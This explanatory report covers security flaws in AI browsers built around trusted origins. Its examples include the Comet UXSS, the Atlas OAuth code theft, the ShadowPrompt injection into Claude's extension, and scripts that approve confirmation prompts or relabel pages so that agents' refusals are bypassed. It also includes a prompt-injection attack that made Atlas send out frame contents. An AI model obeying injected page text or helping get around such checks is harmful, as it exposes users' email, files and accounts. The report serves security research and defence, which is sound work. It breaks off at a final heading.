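# Origin trust and privilege inheritance in AI browser security

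## Web origins, trusted pages and browsers with built-in agents

An AI browser is a web browser with an AI agent, either built in or added through the vendor's extension, that can read web pages and often act on them by clicking, typing and filling in forms. In several of these products, the agent's commands pass through a web page. The vendor runs a chat site, the browser shows it in a tab or sidebar, and code on the site can send the browser commands that ordinary pages can't. The browser uses a page's web address to determine whether the page can send these commands, and accepts them if the address belongs to the vendor.

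Microsoft's Edge works this way. Its Copilot sidebar loads a page from `copilot.microsoft.com`, and a privileged part of the browser accepts commands from that page because of its domain name. In *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers*, Yashar and Shelev (2026), of the security company Varonis, simulated an attacker who had taken over that name. They had their own server answer in place of Microsoft's, and code from that server repeatedly asked the browser for the text of whatever page the user was viewing. This let the researchers copy the contents of a private repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They did not need to find a flaw in GitHub or manipulate the AI model, because the browser accepted the commands as coming from the right address.

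### What counts as the same origin

Browsers identify a page by its origin, which the internet standard *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines as the combination of scheme, host and port. In the address `https://chat.example.com:443/new?id=7`, the scheme is `https` (the protocol), the host is `chat.example.com` (the full name of the server) and the port is 443 (a number that distinguishes between services running on one machine). The rest of the address, `/new?id=7`, is not part of the origin. If an address omits the port, the browser uses the scheme's default, which is 80 for http and 443 for https.

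Two addresses have the same origin only if all three components are identical. Barth's own examples make the rule easy to apply:

| Address compared with `http://example.com/` | Same origin? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| `http://example.com:80/` | Yes | 80 is the default port for http |
| `http://example.com/path/file` | Yes | The path does not count |
| `http://example.com:8080/` | No | Different port |
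| `https://example.com/` | No | Different scheme |
| `http://www.example.com/` | No | Different host |
| `http://example.org/` | No | Different host |

If browsers ignored the scheme when comparing origins, someone tampering with network traffic could corrupt the unencrypted http version of a site and use it to access the encrypted https version. If they ignored the first part of the host name, a page that a student publishes at `example.edu/~student/` would share an origin with the university's grading system at `grades.example.edu`. Browsers do ignore the path, so all the students with pages on `example.edu` share one origin. Barth concedes that the size of an origin is partly an accident of history.

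The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a page from one origin from reading or controlling pages from another. Suppose a user has `attacker.com` open in one tab and `bank.com` in another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) explains that the policy keeps the attacker's page from reading or changing the bank's page, and from reading the cookies the bank uses to recognise a signed-in customer. This separation holds even if the attacker's page embeds the bank's page in a frame.

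The policy deliberately allows some traffic between origins. A page may send information to another origin, show its images and run its scripts, and two pages can exchange messages through a browser function made for that purpose. Imported scripts matter most here because they run with all the privileges of the page that fetched them, so importing a script from another address in effect means trusting whatever that address delivers.

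Browsers do little to isolate pages on the same origin from each other. Barth warns designers against giving a privilege to one page and withholding it from another on the same origin, because the second page can usually get the privilege from the first. An AI browser vendor therefore cannot safely limit trust to the chat page, since a forgotten test page on the same origin is just as useful to an attacker.

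### What DNS and TLS establish

Browsers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to translate the host name in an origin into the numerical address of a server. When a user opens `chat.example.com`, the browser looks up the name and connects to the server at the address it receives. The DNS answer does not by itself prove who runs that server. Over plain http, anyone who can alter or forge the answer can send the browser to their own server, and the browser will treat that server's pages as pages of `chat.example.com`.

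The https scheme adds a check through TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts the connection. The server must present a certificate, a signed statement that a certain cryptographic key belongs to a certain host name. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation on the browser's list of acceptable signers. The server then proves that it holds the private half of the key. If a forged DNS answer sends the browser to an impostor's server, that server fails the check unless the impostor has also obtained a certificate for the name. The impostor may be able to get one, because authorities issue certificates to applicants who show control of a name, and applicants often use DNS to show it. Barth therefore calls https only "more resistant" to DNS compromise. Anyone repeating the Edge simulation against a stranger's computer would also have to get past this check.

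Barth calls the address of a Chrome extension fully secure against DNS compromise because it comes from a cryptographic key and needs no directory. Comet, the AI browser of the search company Perplexity, keeps its agent in such extensions. But Yashar and Shelev found that the extensions accept commands from web pages on domains such as `perplexity.ai`, so the agent's security still depends on DNS and certificates.

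### Where the code came from and who wrote it

When DNS and TLS both work correctly, the browser has good grounds to believe that a page came from a server entitled to use the vendor's domain name. It cannot tell who wrote the code on the page or whether the vendor meant to serve it. A script that an intruder left on the server arrives from the same origin, over the same valid certificate, as one that the vendor's engineers reviewed, and the browser gives both the same powers. Barth classes this as "ambient authority", meaning that content gets its powers from its address.

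This gap has been tolerable for decades, partly because the damage was usually limited. An attacker who ran code on a shop's origin could reach the shop's pages and its customers' accounts there, but the same-origin policy kept the attacker out of the customers' email. That limit does not apply to a trusted origin, meaning one whose pages the browser or its agent extension accepts commands from. The agent has to read and operate pages on every origin to be useful, and the vendor's page can direct it through the bridge, a channel that other pages lack. Privilege inheritance means that whoever controls the code on a trusted origin gains all the powers the browser has granted to that origin.

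The allowlist, the list of origins permitted to use the bridge, determines how many pages an attacker can choose from. An entry may name one host or use a wildcard such as `*.example.com`, which admits every subdomain of a domain. The same-origin policy separates `www.example.com` from `chat.example.com`, but a wildcard entry gives both the same access to the agent.

### The AI browsers on offer in late 2026

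Perplexity still offers Comet under that name. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reported a suit over one of its privacy settings on 30 November. Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, reported that using the agent to control the browser has become more expensive because Perplexity now requires "Computer" credits.

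OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025 and has since discontinued it. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and to a ChatGPT extension or sidebar for Chrome. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that the app has a built-in browser that can log into accounts and a second browser that runs on OpenAI's servers. The published security tests of Atlas therefore don't show how its successors behave.

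Google's assistant is called Gemini in Chrome, and its auto browse feature carries out tasks on web pages. According to McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, Google opened auto browse to subscribers of its cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India in early December 2026. Until then, only the two more expensive plans had included it.

Sources differ on whether Copilot in Edge can act as an agent. Microsoft's *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025) advertised a browser that could complete multi-step actions, but in April 2026 Yashar and Shelev classed Copilot as an assistant that summarised and answered questions without carrying out such tasks by itself. Jungco's *Microsoft Retires ‘Copilot Mode’ as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools* (2026) reported that Microsoft dropped the name Copilot Mode in May and made its features part of Edge. The April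 classification predates Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft released in the business edition of Edge in November. According to *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, users with the right licence can have it work across several pages from the sidebar.

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension for Google Chrome. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it in January and February 2026, under the name Claude for Chrome. They advised particular caution with it because, as an extension, it could insert its own JavaScript into the pages a user visits.

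### Persuading the model and commanding the browser

Cross-site scripting (XSS), the best-known way to run code on somebody else's origin, exploits a flaw in a web page. Typically, the site accepts text from visitors, such as a comment, and prints it into the page without escaping the parts that a browser would read as code. The next visitor's browser runs the attacker's script with the full authority of the site because the script came from the site. Yashar and Shelev regard XSS as the most frequent way into a trusted origin. Even if a vendor removed every XSS bug from its pages, an attacker could still compromise the origin by other means.

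Prompt injection is a different attack, though discussions of AI browsers often conflate the two. It uses text to make an AI model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The attacker only needs the agent to read that text, and does not need a foothold on a trusted origin. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete attack on Atlas in its agent mode. Their test page contained a frame from another origin, a form that submitted itself, and a written instruction to include the frame's contents in any summary and enter the summary into the form. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent followed the instruction, and the form sent the attacker the frame's contents, which the page could not have read itself. The researchers found the preconditions for the same attack in Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet, but did not carry out the full attack on those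 three. They argue that where the preconditions hold, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection.

An attacker who has taken control of a trusted origin can bypass the model. Yashar and Shelev asked Copilot in its chat window to go to `google.com`, and Copilot replied that it could not navigate directly. They then ran a script in the context of the `copilot.microsoft.com` page that called the browser's navigation tool, and Edge went to `google.com`. The call never reached the model, so neither a refusal by the model nor better training against prompt injection would have stopped it.

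Code on a trusted origin may also act through the model by posing as the user. Comet turns off the agent's tools when a prompt arrives in a link from another site, but leaves them on when it comes from the address bar or Perplexity's official onboarding pages. Yashar and Shelev tested a link from another site and found that the block worked. A script on a page the browser treats as the user's own interface might well face no such block, and little would mark its request to the model as suspect text from the web. The researchers list launching the agent with a "poisoned" context among the things an attacker could do with the bridge, but they did not demonstrate it.

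Apart from XSS, an attacker has four main ways to control the code that runs on a trusted origin. Yashar and Shelev name three of them: DNS spoofing, subdomain takeover and code execution on the server. Of these, they tried only impersonation of the site, in the Edge simulation. In DNS spoofing or hijacking, the attacker forges or changes the answers that translate a domain name into a server address, so that the attacker's machine replies in place of the vendor's. Subdomain takeover exploits a dangling subdomain, whose DNS record still points to a service its owner has given up. Anyone who can claim that service can publish pages under the vendor's domain. An intruder who can run programs on the server that delivers the site can alter the vendor's pages at their source. The fourth way is through a browser extension on the user's own computer, which can insert a script after the genuine page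 has arrived if it has permission to change the vendor's site.

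## How a vendor's web page gives orders to the browser

Code on a trusted origin is useful to an attacker because the vendor has built a way for pages there to command the browser. Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Edge all derive from Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is also built on, but each vendor built its command mechanism differently.

Chromium runs web pages in renderer processes, sandboxed programs that have no direct access to the user's files or the browser's controls. A separate browser process, outside the sandbox, opens tabs and stores settings. When a page needs something from outside its sandbox, its renderer must request it by sending the browser process a message. An ordinary page has no message that makes the browser open the user's mailbox and return the text, but an AI browser needs one, along with a rule about who may send it.

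### Comet: an extension that accepts messages from web pages

Perplexity ships Comet with three of its own extensions. Yashar and Shelev found that one carries out the agent's tasks, another displays the chat in a side panel, and the third records how the tasks went. Comet grants permissions to all three without asking the user, who can't remove the extensions or turn them off on the browser's extensions page.

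By default, web pages cannot contact a browser extension. A developer who wants to allow this must list the permitted pages under `externally_connectable` in the extension's manifest, the file that declares its permissions. According to Chrome for Developers, Google's documentation site, a developer can use a wildcard to admit all subdomains of a domain, and can admit pages that arrive over unencrypted http. Chrome rejects a pattern that covers the whole web or everything under an ending such as `.com`.

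*Securing Perplexity’s AI Browser from a One-Click UXSS* (2025), by Hacktron, a company that sells automated security testing, reproduces the entry in Comet's list, `https://*.perplexity.ai/*`. The entry excluded http pages but admitted every https page on every Perplexity subdomain, including pages unrelated to the assistant.

A command then travels from the page to the agent in five steps:

1. A page on `perplexity.ai` calls the function `chrome.runtime.sendMessage`, naming the extension it wants to reach and the command. According to MDN's *externally_connectable*, Chrome offers this function only when at least one extension is listening for messages. In Comet, Yashar and Shelev found it on Perplexity's pages and not on `google.com`.
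2. The page's renderer passes the message to the browser process through Mojo, Chromium's system for carrying messages between processes.
3. The browser process looks up which origin belongs to the renderer that sent the message and compares it with the extension's list. It ignores HTTP headers, which a sender could fake. If the origin is not on the list, the browser process drops the message and the extension never receives it.
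4. If the origin is on the list, the browser process hands the message to the extension's service worker, a background script that runs in a process of its own. If the worker is idle, the browser starts it first.
5. The service worker reads the command and runs the tool it names.

Some tools only fetch a page's text or search the user's tab groups. To click and type, the extension uses its more powerful `debugger` permission, which gives it access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface for inspecting and operating a browser from another program. The extension can then click at a given point on the screen, scroll, or type into a form on any site the user has open. For these longer tasks, the page only starts the process. The extension then connects to Perplexity's servers, which send it the individual clicks and pauses.

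Hacktron's researchers also read the extension's code for sorting incoming messages. Besides the command for calling a tool, they found commands such as `RUN_IDLE_TEST` and `TEST_RUN_ACTION`, presumably written for Perplexity's own testing. Any page on the allowlist could send those too. In August 2025, Perplexity patched the flaw within a day of Hacktron's report, but the bridge remained. Yashar and Shelev described the same arrangement of extension and permitted domains in April 2026.

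### Atlas: internal messaging opened to OpenAI's pages

OpenAI's Atlas consisted of a Mac application, which drew the windows and menus, and a separate Chromium engine, which loaded the web pages. The two communicated through Mojo. OpenAI let its own web pages use Mojo too, so they could communicate with the browser without an extension.

Chrome normally lets JavaScript use Mojo only on the browser's internal pages, such as `chrome://settings` and `chrome://downloads`, which come with the browser and need to change settings or show downloaded files. Pedhapati and sudi found in *Pwning OpenAI Atlas* that Atlas extended this access to every page on `*.chatgpt.com` and `*.openai.com`. Anyone with a copy of Atlas could confirm this by typing `Mojo` into the developer console, a panel for running code inside the current page. The console returned an object on `chatgpt.com` and "undefined" on an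 unrelated site.

With that object, a page could connect to a named set of browser functions. One set, `LocalToolHandler`, had a function that returned the names of the available tools and another that ran a tool the page chose. Pedhapati and sudi found tools for opening, closing and listing tabs, searching the browsing history, adding bookmarks and changing the browser's preferences.

Comet checks each message when it arrives. Atlas seems to have controlled access earlier, when it gave a page the Mojo object or withheld it, and the researchers describe no later check on who was calling. They successfully made their own calls through a flaw in OpenAI's user forum, so Atlas evidently treated the forum and the chat page alike.

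OpenAI fixed the reported flaw in version 1.2025.288.15. It seems to have kept the design, since Yashar and Shelev still described Mojo as open to OpenAI's domains four months before Atlas closed.

### Edge: an internal page that relays orders

Microsoft's Copilot website, `copilot.microsoft.com`, loads in a frame inside `edge://discover-chat-v2`, an internal browser page with access to Mojo. The website can act on the browser only by sending requests to that outer page.

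The Copilot page sends its request with `postMessage`, the browser function that lets pages of different origins exchange messages. The browser attaches the sender's origin to the message, and code in the outer page checks that origin against an allowlist. In the extract that Yashar and Shelev published, the code accepts only `copilot.microsoft.com`. If the origin matches, the outer page calls the corresponding Mojo function and the browser carries out the request. Microsoft connected the outer page to only a particular set of Mojo functions, so even a hijacked Copilot page can't request anything beyond that set.

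The Copilot page exposed more browser tools than a user of the chat would have guessed. After the chat told Yashar and Shelev that it could not navigate to `google.com`, they did so from a script on the page. The page's JavaScript also listed other tools, including one for screenshots, which they report as exposed but do not show running. It also contained functions for autonomous work that, as far as the researchers could tell, Microsoft had not yet enabled.

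So the restriction on navigation applied to the chat, but the outer page did not enforce it. A designer might well leave a tool out of the chat until the model can use it reliably, and consider the tool switched off. But a script on the Copilot page can use the tool as soon as the outer page will run it. The April inventory predates Copilot Cowork and is probably out of date.

### What the origin check proves

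The three bridges differ most in how many pages they admit and in where the check takes place.

| | Comet | Atlas | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may send | Any page on `*.perplexity.ai` | Any page on `*.chatgpt.com` or `*.openai.com` | Pages on `copilot.microsoft.com` |
| Who checks | The browser process, for each message | The browser, when it gives a page the Mojo object | The internal page, for each message |
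| Who acts | The agent extension | The browser, through Mojo | The browser, through the Mojo functions open to the internal page |

In Comet and Edge, the sender cannot choose which origin is checked. If a page at `attacker.com` copies the Perplexity site exactly and sends the same message to the same extension, the check still blocks the message, because Chromium recorded that it loaded the page from `attacker.com`. This protection is useful because it keeps nearly all web pages from reaching the bridge, including any whose hidden text might fool the model.

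However, every script running in a trusted origin passes the origin check, including a visitor-statistics script that the page imported from another company. A matching origin also doesn't show that the user asked for anything or that the model chose the action.

Microsoft's entry names one exact host, so Microsoft has only that host to secure. Perplexity's and OpenAI's wildcards also covered sites that other teams run for other purposes. Hacktron's researchers used flaws in two of these, a fellowship site and a user forum.

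It also matters who wrote the check. Comet relies on a comparison inside Chromium's browser process, which every Chromium browser shares and many people have examined. Edge relies on JavaScript that Microsoft wrote for its internal page. Yashar and Shelev report no mistake in that code, but a custom check like this is easy to get wrong, as mobile app developers had already discovered.

### Why the orders come from a website

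Yashar and Shelev explain that Comet needs a bridge because its model runs on Perplexity's servers, while the tabs are on the user's computer. The ordinary rules of the web give a remote service no way to operate the browser, so something on the user's side has to relay the model's commands.

That explains the connection to the servers, but the commands don't have to come from a web page. Comet's extension already opens its own connection to Perplexity once a task has started. Brave's assistant, Leo, also answers questions in a sidebar, and its interface loads from files inside the browser.

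Convenience probably explains the rest. These companies had a chat website before they had a browser, and showing it in a sidebar saves them from building and maintaining a second interface. They can also change the website for all users at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. Opera once fixed a serious flaw in its browser this way, by deleting files from its servers. An intruder who gets control of the site can change it for all users just as quickly.

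Browser vendors gave chosen domains special powers before AI browsers existed. *CrossBarking*, a report on Opera by the security company Guardio's research team, Guardio Labs, calls this the "go-to method" for adding distinctive features to a Chromium-based browser and says that every vendor building on Chromium does it. Leo is at least a partial exception, but Google and Opera both did it for years, and their experience shows what happens to such bridges over time.

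### Google's Hangouts extension

In October 2013 a Chromium developer with the username vrk added a small extension to the browser for Hangouts, Google's video-calling service. *Bundle Hangouts Services extension with Chrome* (vrk, 2013), the public code review for the change, proposed an `externally_connectable` entry that admitted any address on a Google subdomain whose path began with `/hangouts`, over http or https. A few hours after the change went in, another developer, Mustafa Emre Acer, asked whether the entry could be limited to https. vrk replied that the Hangouts team ran test copies over http and that the limit would make testing "a bit inconvenient".

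In a later manifest in Chromium's public code, Google restricted its own sites to https but dropped the path, so the pattern became `https://*.google.com/*`. A second entry, marked for tests, admitted pages served from the user's own computer. Even with the path in place, a hostile script elsewhere on the same Google host could probably have worked through a Hangouts page, so the path had offered limited protection.

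The extension's permissions covered processor and memory readings, audio settings, call logs and screen capture. Few people outside Google seem to have noticed the extension until July 2024, when the programmer Luca Casonato posted about it. In *hangout_services/thunk.js*, Willison (2024) describes pasting a short command into the developer console on a Google page and getting back the model of his processor and how busy each core was. The extension responded because the command ran in a page on Google's domain, even though Google had not written it. Willison also reports that a Google employee confirmed the readings were for a troubleshooting feature in Google Meet.

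Most of the complaints concerned competition. Google's video service could measure the load on a user's computer but a rival's could not, and TechSpot connected this with the European Union's Digital Markets Act. In *Digital Markets Act, Google, Chrome extensions*, Olejnik argued that Google might be breaching that law and described the extension as a bypass of the same-origin policy. That description is loose, because the readings he lists concern the computer's load and not the contents of other sites. The extension did, however, give a page information that the sandbox normally withholds.

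Olejnik names Edge and Brave among the browsers that inherited the extension with Chromium's code. Brave said in a thread on its forum, *Built in Google Tracking Extension*, that it had turned the extension off by default and would eventually remove it. Perplexity may have left the extension out of Comet, since Yashar and Shelev found no messaging function on `google.com` in that browser.

### Opera's privileged domains

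Opera's bridge could do much more damage. Opera's My Flow feature sends notes and files between a user's phone and computer through a chat-like web page. Guardio Labs' *MyFlaw* describes the built-in extension behind it, which accepted messages from `*.flow.opera.com` and from a second domain Opera used for testing. On request, the extension would save a file to the user's disk and open it, and if the file was a program, opening it would run it.

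Opera had protected the current My Flow page well against foreign scripts. Guardio's researchers found a version more than two years old that was still on the server and lacked those protections. They built a browser extension, disguised as an ad blocker, that opened the old page and replaced its script with their own. Their script could then use the bridge to put a program on a Windows or macOS computer and run it.

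As a further safeguard, the bridge opened a file only if the request followed a click, which is a rough test of whether the user wants the file opened. The researchers changed the old page to look like a "thank you for installing" notice that invited the user to click anywhere, so a click showed that someone was present but not that they wanted to open a file.

Guardio told Opera about the flaw on 17 November 2023, and by 22 November Opera had removed the unsafe pages from its servers. Opera (2024) later objected to headlines that presented the flaw as a current danger, and noted that the repair had taken five days. Opera kept the bridge, telling Guardio that its structure was the safest option that would not break key functions. Guardio replied, in effect, that another forgotten page or a new XSS flaw would make the bridge exploitable again.

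Within a year the same team reported CrossBarking, which involved a broader set of privileges. Opera had let certain domains use private browser functions directly, without going through an extension. These included `opera.com` and its subdomains, Opera's publicly reachable development sites, and domains of other companies (VK, Instagram and Yandex) whose services Opera had built into its toolbar. Depending on the domain, a page could take screenshots of open tabs, read cookies or change any of the browser's settings. Guardio demonstrated the last of these with a test extension that promised a picture of a puppy on every page. The extension used one of the development sites to change the browser's DNS server setting.

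Opera released a fix on 24 September 2024. Guardio reports that Opera agreed to its suggestion to block extensions from running scripts on the privileged domains, and also withdrew the privileges of the three outside companies. Opera's *Addressing the “CrossBarking” vulnerability discovered in collaboration with Guardio* (2024) said that no user had been affected as far as the company knew, and promised to review how the browser enables such features for web apps. Opera's own pages kept their access, so, as Guardio noted, an XSS flaw on one of them could still be exploited.

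### Mobile apps that embed web pages

In Guardio's two attacks on Opera, the origin check worked as designed, and the attacker's script ran on a page that passed it. *Identity Confusion in WebView-based Mobile App-in-app Ecosystems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines 47 "super-apps", such as WeChat, Alipay and TikTok, in which the check itself often failed. Super-apps run smaller apps from other companies. These smaller apps consist largely of web pages and call the host app's privileged functions through a bridge, so the host has to identify the caller. All 47 super-apps made at least one kind of mistake in doing so. Of the 47, 38 let an attacker gain extra privileges and 35 leaked private data.

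Many of the mistakes concerned the domain name. The host app typically checks the address that the embedded browser is showing, which may not be the address of the page or frame that sent the command. A hostile page can send a command and immediately redirect to a trusted site, so that the host reads the trusted address when it checks. If an advertisement in a frame sends the command, several of the standard Android functions return the address of the page around it. Chromium's check in Comet avoids the redirect problem by looking up the process that sent the message, and in Edge `postMessage` attaches the origin of the sending frame.

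Other host apps checked the right address but compared it incorrectly. Some tested only whether the address ended in a permitted name, so an entry for `benign.com` also admitted `maliciousbenign.com`. Comet and Atlas also used wildcards, but a wildcard such as `*.perplexity.ai` requires a dot before the domain, so only someone who controls Perplexity's domain names can create a matching host.

Some super-apps also required a secret token with each command, which should help when checking a page's address isn't enough. The researchers bypassed this protection in WeChat by using a flaw in its address check to load their own page inside a popular shopping app. The page then requested a token from the shopping company's server, which issued one to anyone who asked. With the token, the page could call an undocumented WeChat function that downloads and installs Android apps. Zhang and colleagues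 reported their findings to the developers and helped them with repairs. The Alipay repairs took half a year of monthly meetings.

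## What code on a trusted page can make the agent do

Researchers have published three attacks that use an XSS flaw on one of a vendor's lesser-known hosts to send commands to an AI browser. The targets were Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. All three attacks were tests, and the vendors have since fixed the flaws. The attacks show how much power an attacker gains by running code on a trusted origin, and most of the results also apply to attackers who gain that access without XSS.

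### Why the XSS results apply to other attacks

Pages of the same origin can take over each other's privileges, as Barth warned. Jackson and Barth had already named this problem "origin contamination" in their 2008 paper *Beware of Finer-Grained Origins*, which listed browser features affected by it.

One of their examples resembles an AI browser's bridge. Firefox let pages from a digitally signed archive ask the user for extra powers, such as installing software, and Firefox's prompt named the company that had signed the archive. An attacker could copy an archive signed by Yahoo to their own site and insert a script into any file in it, even the licence text. Firefox would then request those powers in Yahoo's name, although Yahoo had not written the script.

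On large sites, many unrelated applications can share an origin. In a proposal for dividing origins into smaller units, Chromium's developers wrote that hundreds of separate applications share `www.google.com`, and that an XSS flaw in one compromises the rest.

Comet accepts the same commands from a script in a Perplexity page whether the script got there through an XSS flaw, a hijacked server or a browser extension that writes into the page. The security company LayerX found the same weakness in Claude's extension, which trusted `claude.ai` but had no way to identify who was running code there.

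How the attacker gets in still affects how hard the attack is and how many people it reaches. With XSS, the victim usually has to open a link or visit the attacker's page, and the site's own defences may block the script. An intruder on the vendor's server avoids both obstacles and can reach everyone who loads the page.

### Comet: other sites, local files and the agent

Hacktron's researchers got into Comet through the logout page on `fellowship.perplexity.ai`. A link to that page could specify where to send the visitor afterwards. The page didn't check that this was an ordinary web address, so the researchers could supply a script instead. A Cloudflare firewall blocked their scripts until a colleague found a way to disguise one. After that, a victim only had to open the link for the script to run.

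Hacktron's script could send messages to Comet's agent extension. Hacktron found that `RUN_IDLE_TEST`, a test command still in the extension, would open an address and return a snapshot of the page's text and structure. The published example uses `google.com`, but the command also accepted `file://` addresses, which refer to files on the user's disk, so a web page could have read those files too.

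The researchers then used the extension's ordinary tools to read email. One call opened Gmail in a tab, and another returned the page's text. Because Comet opened the tab with the user's cookies, Gmail showed the signed-in user's mailbox. The extension's code also included a tool for taking a screenshot of the visible tab.

These calls let the script read other sites but not click or type on them. To click and type, the researchers used the `startAgentFromPerplexity` command, which gave Comet's agent a task to carry out in the browser. In their demonstration, they read the contents of a Gmail account and changed the user's name on Perplexity. Security researchers call this kind of attack universal XSS, or UXSS, because a flaw on one site gives the attacker power over pages on every site.

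The team also tried to run programs on the user's computer by using Chromium's privileged internal pages and by installing a malicious extension with extensive permissions, but neither attempt worked. Perplexity paid them a $6,000 bounty.

### Atlas: login codes in tab addresses

The flaw in Atlas's case was on `forum.openai.com`, OpenAI's user forum. A chat page there listened for messages from other windows, and one type of message made it go to a new address. The page checked neither the sender nor the address, so another site could open the forum in a window and send it a script in place of an address. This worked only if the visitor was signed in to the forum, so Pedhapati and sudi used a second flaw to sign the visitor in without asking. The sign-in links expired quickly, and they automated creating new ones.

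Their script could then call Atlas's browser tools. None of the ten tools they listed returned the text of a page, so they could not open Gmail and read it as they had in Comet. But the tool that listed open tabs returned each tab's full address, which sometimes contains a secret.

OAuth, the protocol behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", puts a secret in an address for a moment. Services also use it to link accounts, for example when a user lets ChatGPT read their code on GitHub. The exchange usually works like this:

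1. ChatGPT sends the browser to a GitHub page. The address identifies ChatGPT and includes the address to return to.
2. GitHub checks that the user is signed in and has approved the connection. If the user approved it earlier, GitHub may not ask again.
3. GitHub sends the browser back to ChatGPT with an authorization code in the return address.
4. ChatGPT's server exchanges the code for an access token, a longer-lasting key to the user's data on GitHub.

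The same-origin policy normally prevents other sites from seeing the address in the third step. In Atlas, the researchers' script itself opened the GitHub page, then requested the list of tabs for twenty seconds, pausing about a hundredth of a second between requests. The requests were frequent enough to catch the return address containing the code.

An authorization code normally works only once, so the attacker has to obtain it before the app uses it. The attacker can then submit it to the app in their own session, and the app connects the attacker's account to the victim's data. Pedhapati and sudi demonstrated this only on GitHub, where they used a stolen code to get into a victim's repositories. They say the method also works with Reddit and Facebook. Earlier attacks of this kind needed another flaw to leak the address containing the code, but Atlas provided it through one of its own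 tools.

The official record makes the flaw sound milder. NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, mentions access to browsing history and the ability to open and close tabs. OpenAI rated the severity 6.0 out of 10, or medium, assuming no effect on systems other than Atlas. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the access to GitHub.

Several attempts to go further failed. The researchers tried to save a bookmark containing a script that would run on whatever site the user had open, but Atlas rejected such bookmarks, and the researchers had no way to click one. They also tried to run a script in an open Google tab by navigating that tab to a script address, but this failed too.

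Researchers looking for a way to run a program on the computer examined a function that passed links to macOS to open. If the function had passed along the location of a program on the disk, macOS might have started that program. But Atlas treated any local file address as internal and opened it in a tab instead.

The researchers also tried to launch Atlas's agent and have it send a victim's emails to their server, but failed. They noted the agent's unusual architecture. Their failure doesn't prove that the attack was impossible, since they were working from the compiled program without its source code. OpenAI paid them $5,000.

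### ShadowPrompt: requests in the user's name

The ShadowPrompt flaw in Claude's Chrome extension let an attacker write requests to the model. Koi Security, which monitors browser extensions, reported it to Anthropic in December 2025. The Hacker News (2026) covered Koi researcher Oren Yomtov's work in March 2026. The extension had more than 3 million users.

Anthropic had built the extension to accept a message used in its introductory tour. Any page on `*.claude.ai` could send this message with some text, and the extension passed the text to Claude as if the user had typed it. The extension did not check that the text was one of the tour's examples.

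Yomtov still needed a page under `claude.ai` where he could run code. Arkose Labs, a supplier, hosted its CAPTCHA, a test to distinguish people from automated programs, on `a-cdn.claude.ai`. The CAPTCHA file's address contained a version number, so he tried lower numbers until he found an outdated version that was still online. That version accepted messages from any website and displayed their text without removing code that a browser would run.

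An attacker's page could load this old file in an invisible frame, send it a script, and have the script send Claude a prompt. The victim only had to visit the page. In Koi's demonstration, a malicious website used this method to steal an access token for the victim's Google account, which gave lasting access to Gmail, Drive and Contacts. Koi says an attacker could also send emails and export the victim's conversations with Claude.

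An attacker could use the outdated CAPTCHA file in the same way as Opera's forgotten My Flow page, but the file came from another company, Arkose. Anthropic's wildcard gave Arkose's code the same access to the extension as the Claude website had, although a CAPTCHA had no reason to send Claude prompts.

### Tool calls and prompts

The attacker's script could only make requests, which Claude could still refuse, so Yomtov slightly overstated the attack when he said that an attacker "completely controls your browser".

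A direct tool call runs a browser function without going through the model, so the model can't refuse it. Hacktron's script used direct calls to make Comet open Gmail and return the text. Researchers also used them to get the list of tabs in Atlas, and Yashar and Shelev used one to navigate in Edge. The browser's code limits these calls by determining which functions a page can call and what each function will accept. In Atlas, those limits kept the researchers from reading page text.

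When code on a trusted page sends the agent a prompt as if it came from the user, the model works out the steps. The attacker doesn't need to know any tool names, and the agent can adapt to whatever it finds on a page. In Comet, the researchers could click on things in other sites only through the agent. But the model may refuse a suspicious request, and the vendor can make the agent ask for the user's approval before taking a serious action.

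Two later tests suggest that an attacker who can pose as the user can often get past these obstacles. Both used a browser extension to run code on `claude.ai`. LayerX reported the first to Anthropic in April 2026. When Claude asked for confirmation before sending an email, the researchers' script approved the request in the user's name. The script could not read Claude's side panel, so it repeated the approval, and the researchers judged the result by whether the email went out.

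Claude consistently blocked some actions in LayerX's test, such as sharing an organisation's Google Drive files with outsiders. The researchers got around this by changing the labels on the page so that sharing looked harmless to Claude. An attacker who could run code only on `claude.ai` could not have changed a Google page directly, and so might have found this block harder to bypass.

In *ThisBash Escape*, published in November 2026, Weizman ran a program on the user's computer through Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's agent for the computer. Dispatch also accepted tasks from a signed-in session on the Claude website. His script sent four prompts asking Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, but continued after a reassuring follow-up written as if by the user. The package then opened the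 calculator, a harmless stand-in for malware.

Claude Desktop asked for approval, but the buttons appeared on the web page the script controlled, and the script clicked them. Weizman's team ran the browser and Claude Desktop on the same computer. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the team described an attack on a second computer signed in to the same account but did not demonstrate it, and they reported no real-world attacks.

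A vendor can make inherited prompts less useful to an attacker by setting their wording in advance. The Hacker News (2026) examined the version of Claude's Chrome extension available in July 2026 and found that pages on `claude.ai` could no longer send their own prompts and could only start one of nine tasks that Anthropic had written. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task in the side panel.

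### The dispute over programs on the user's computer

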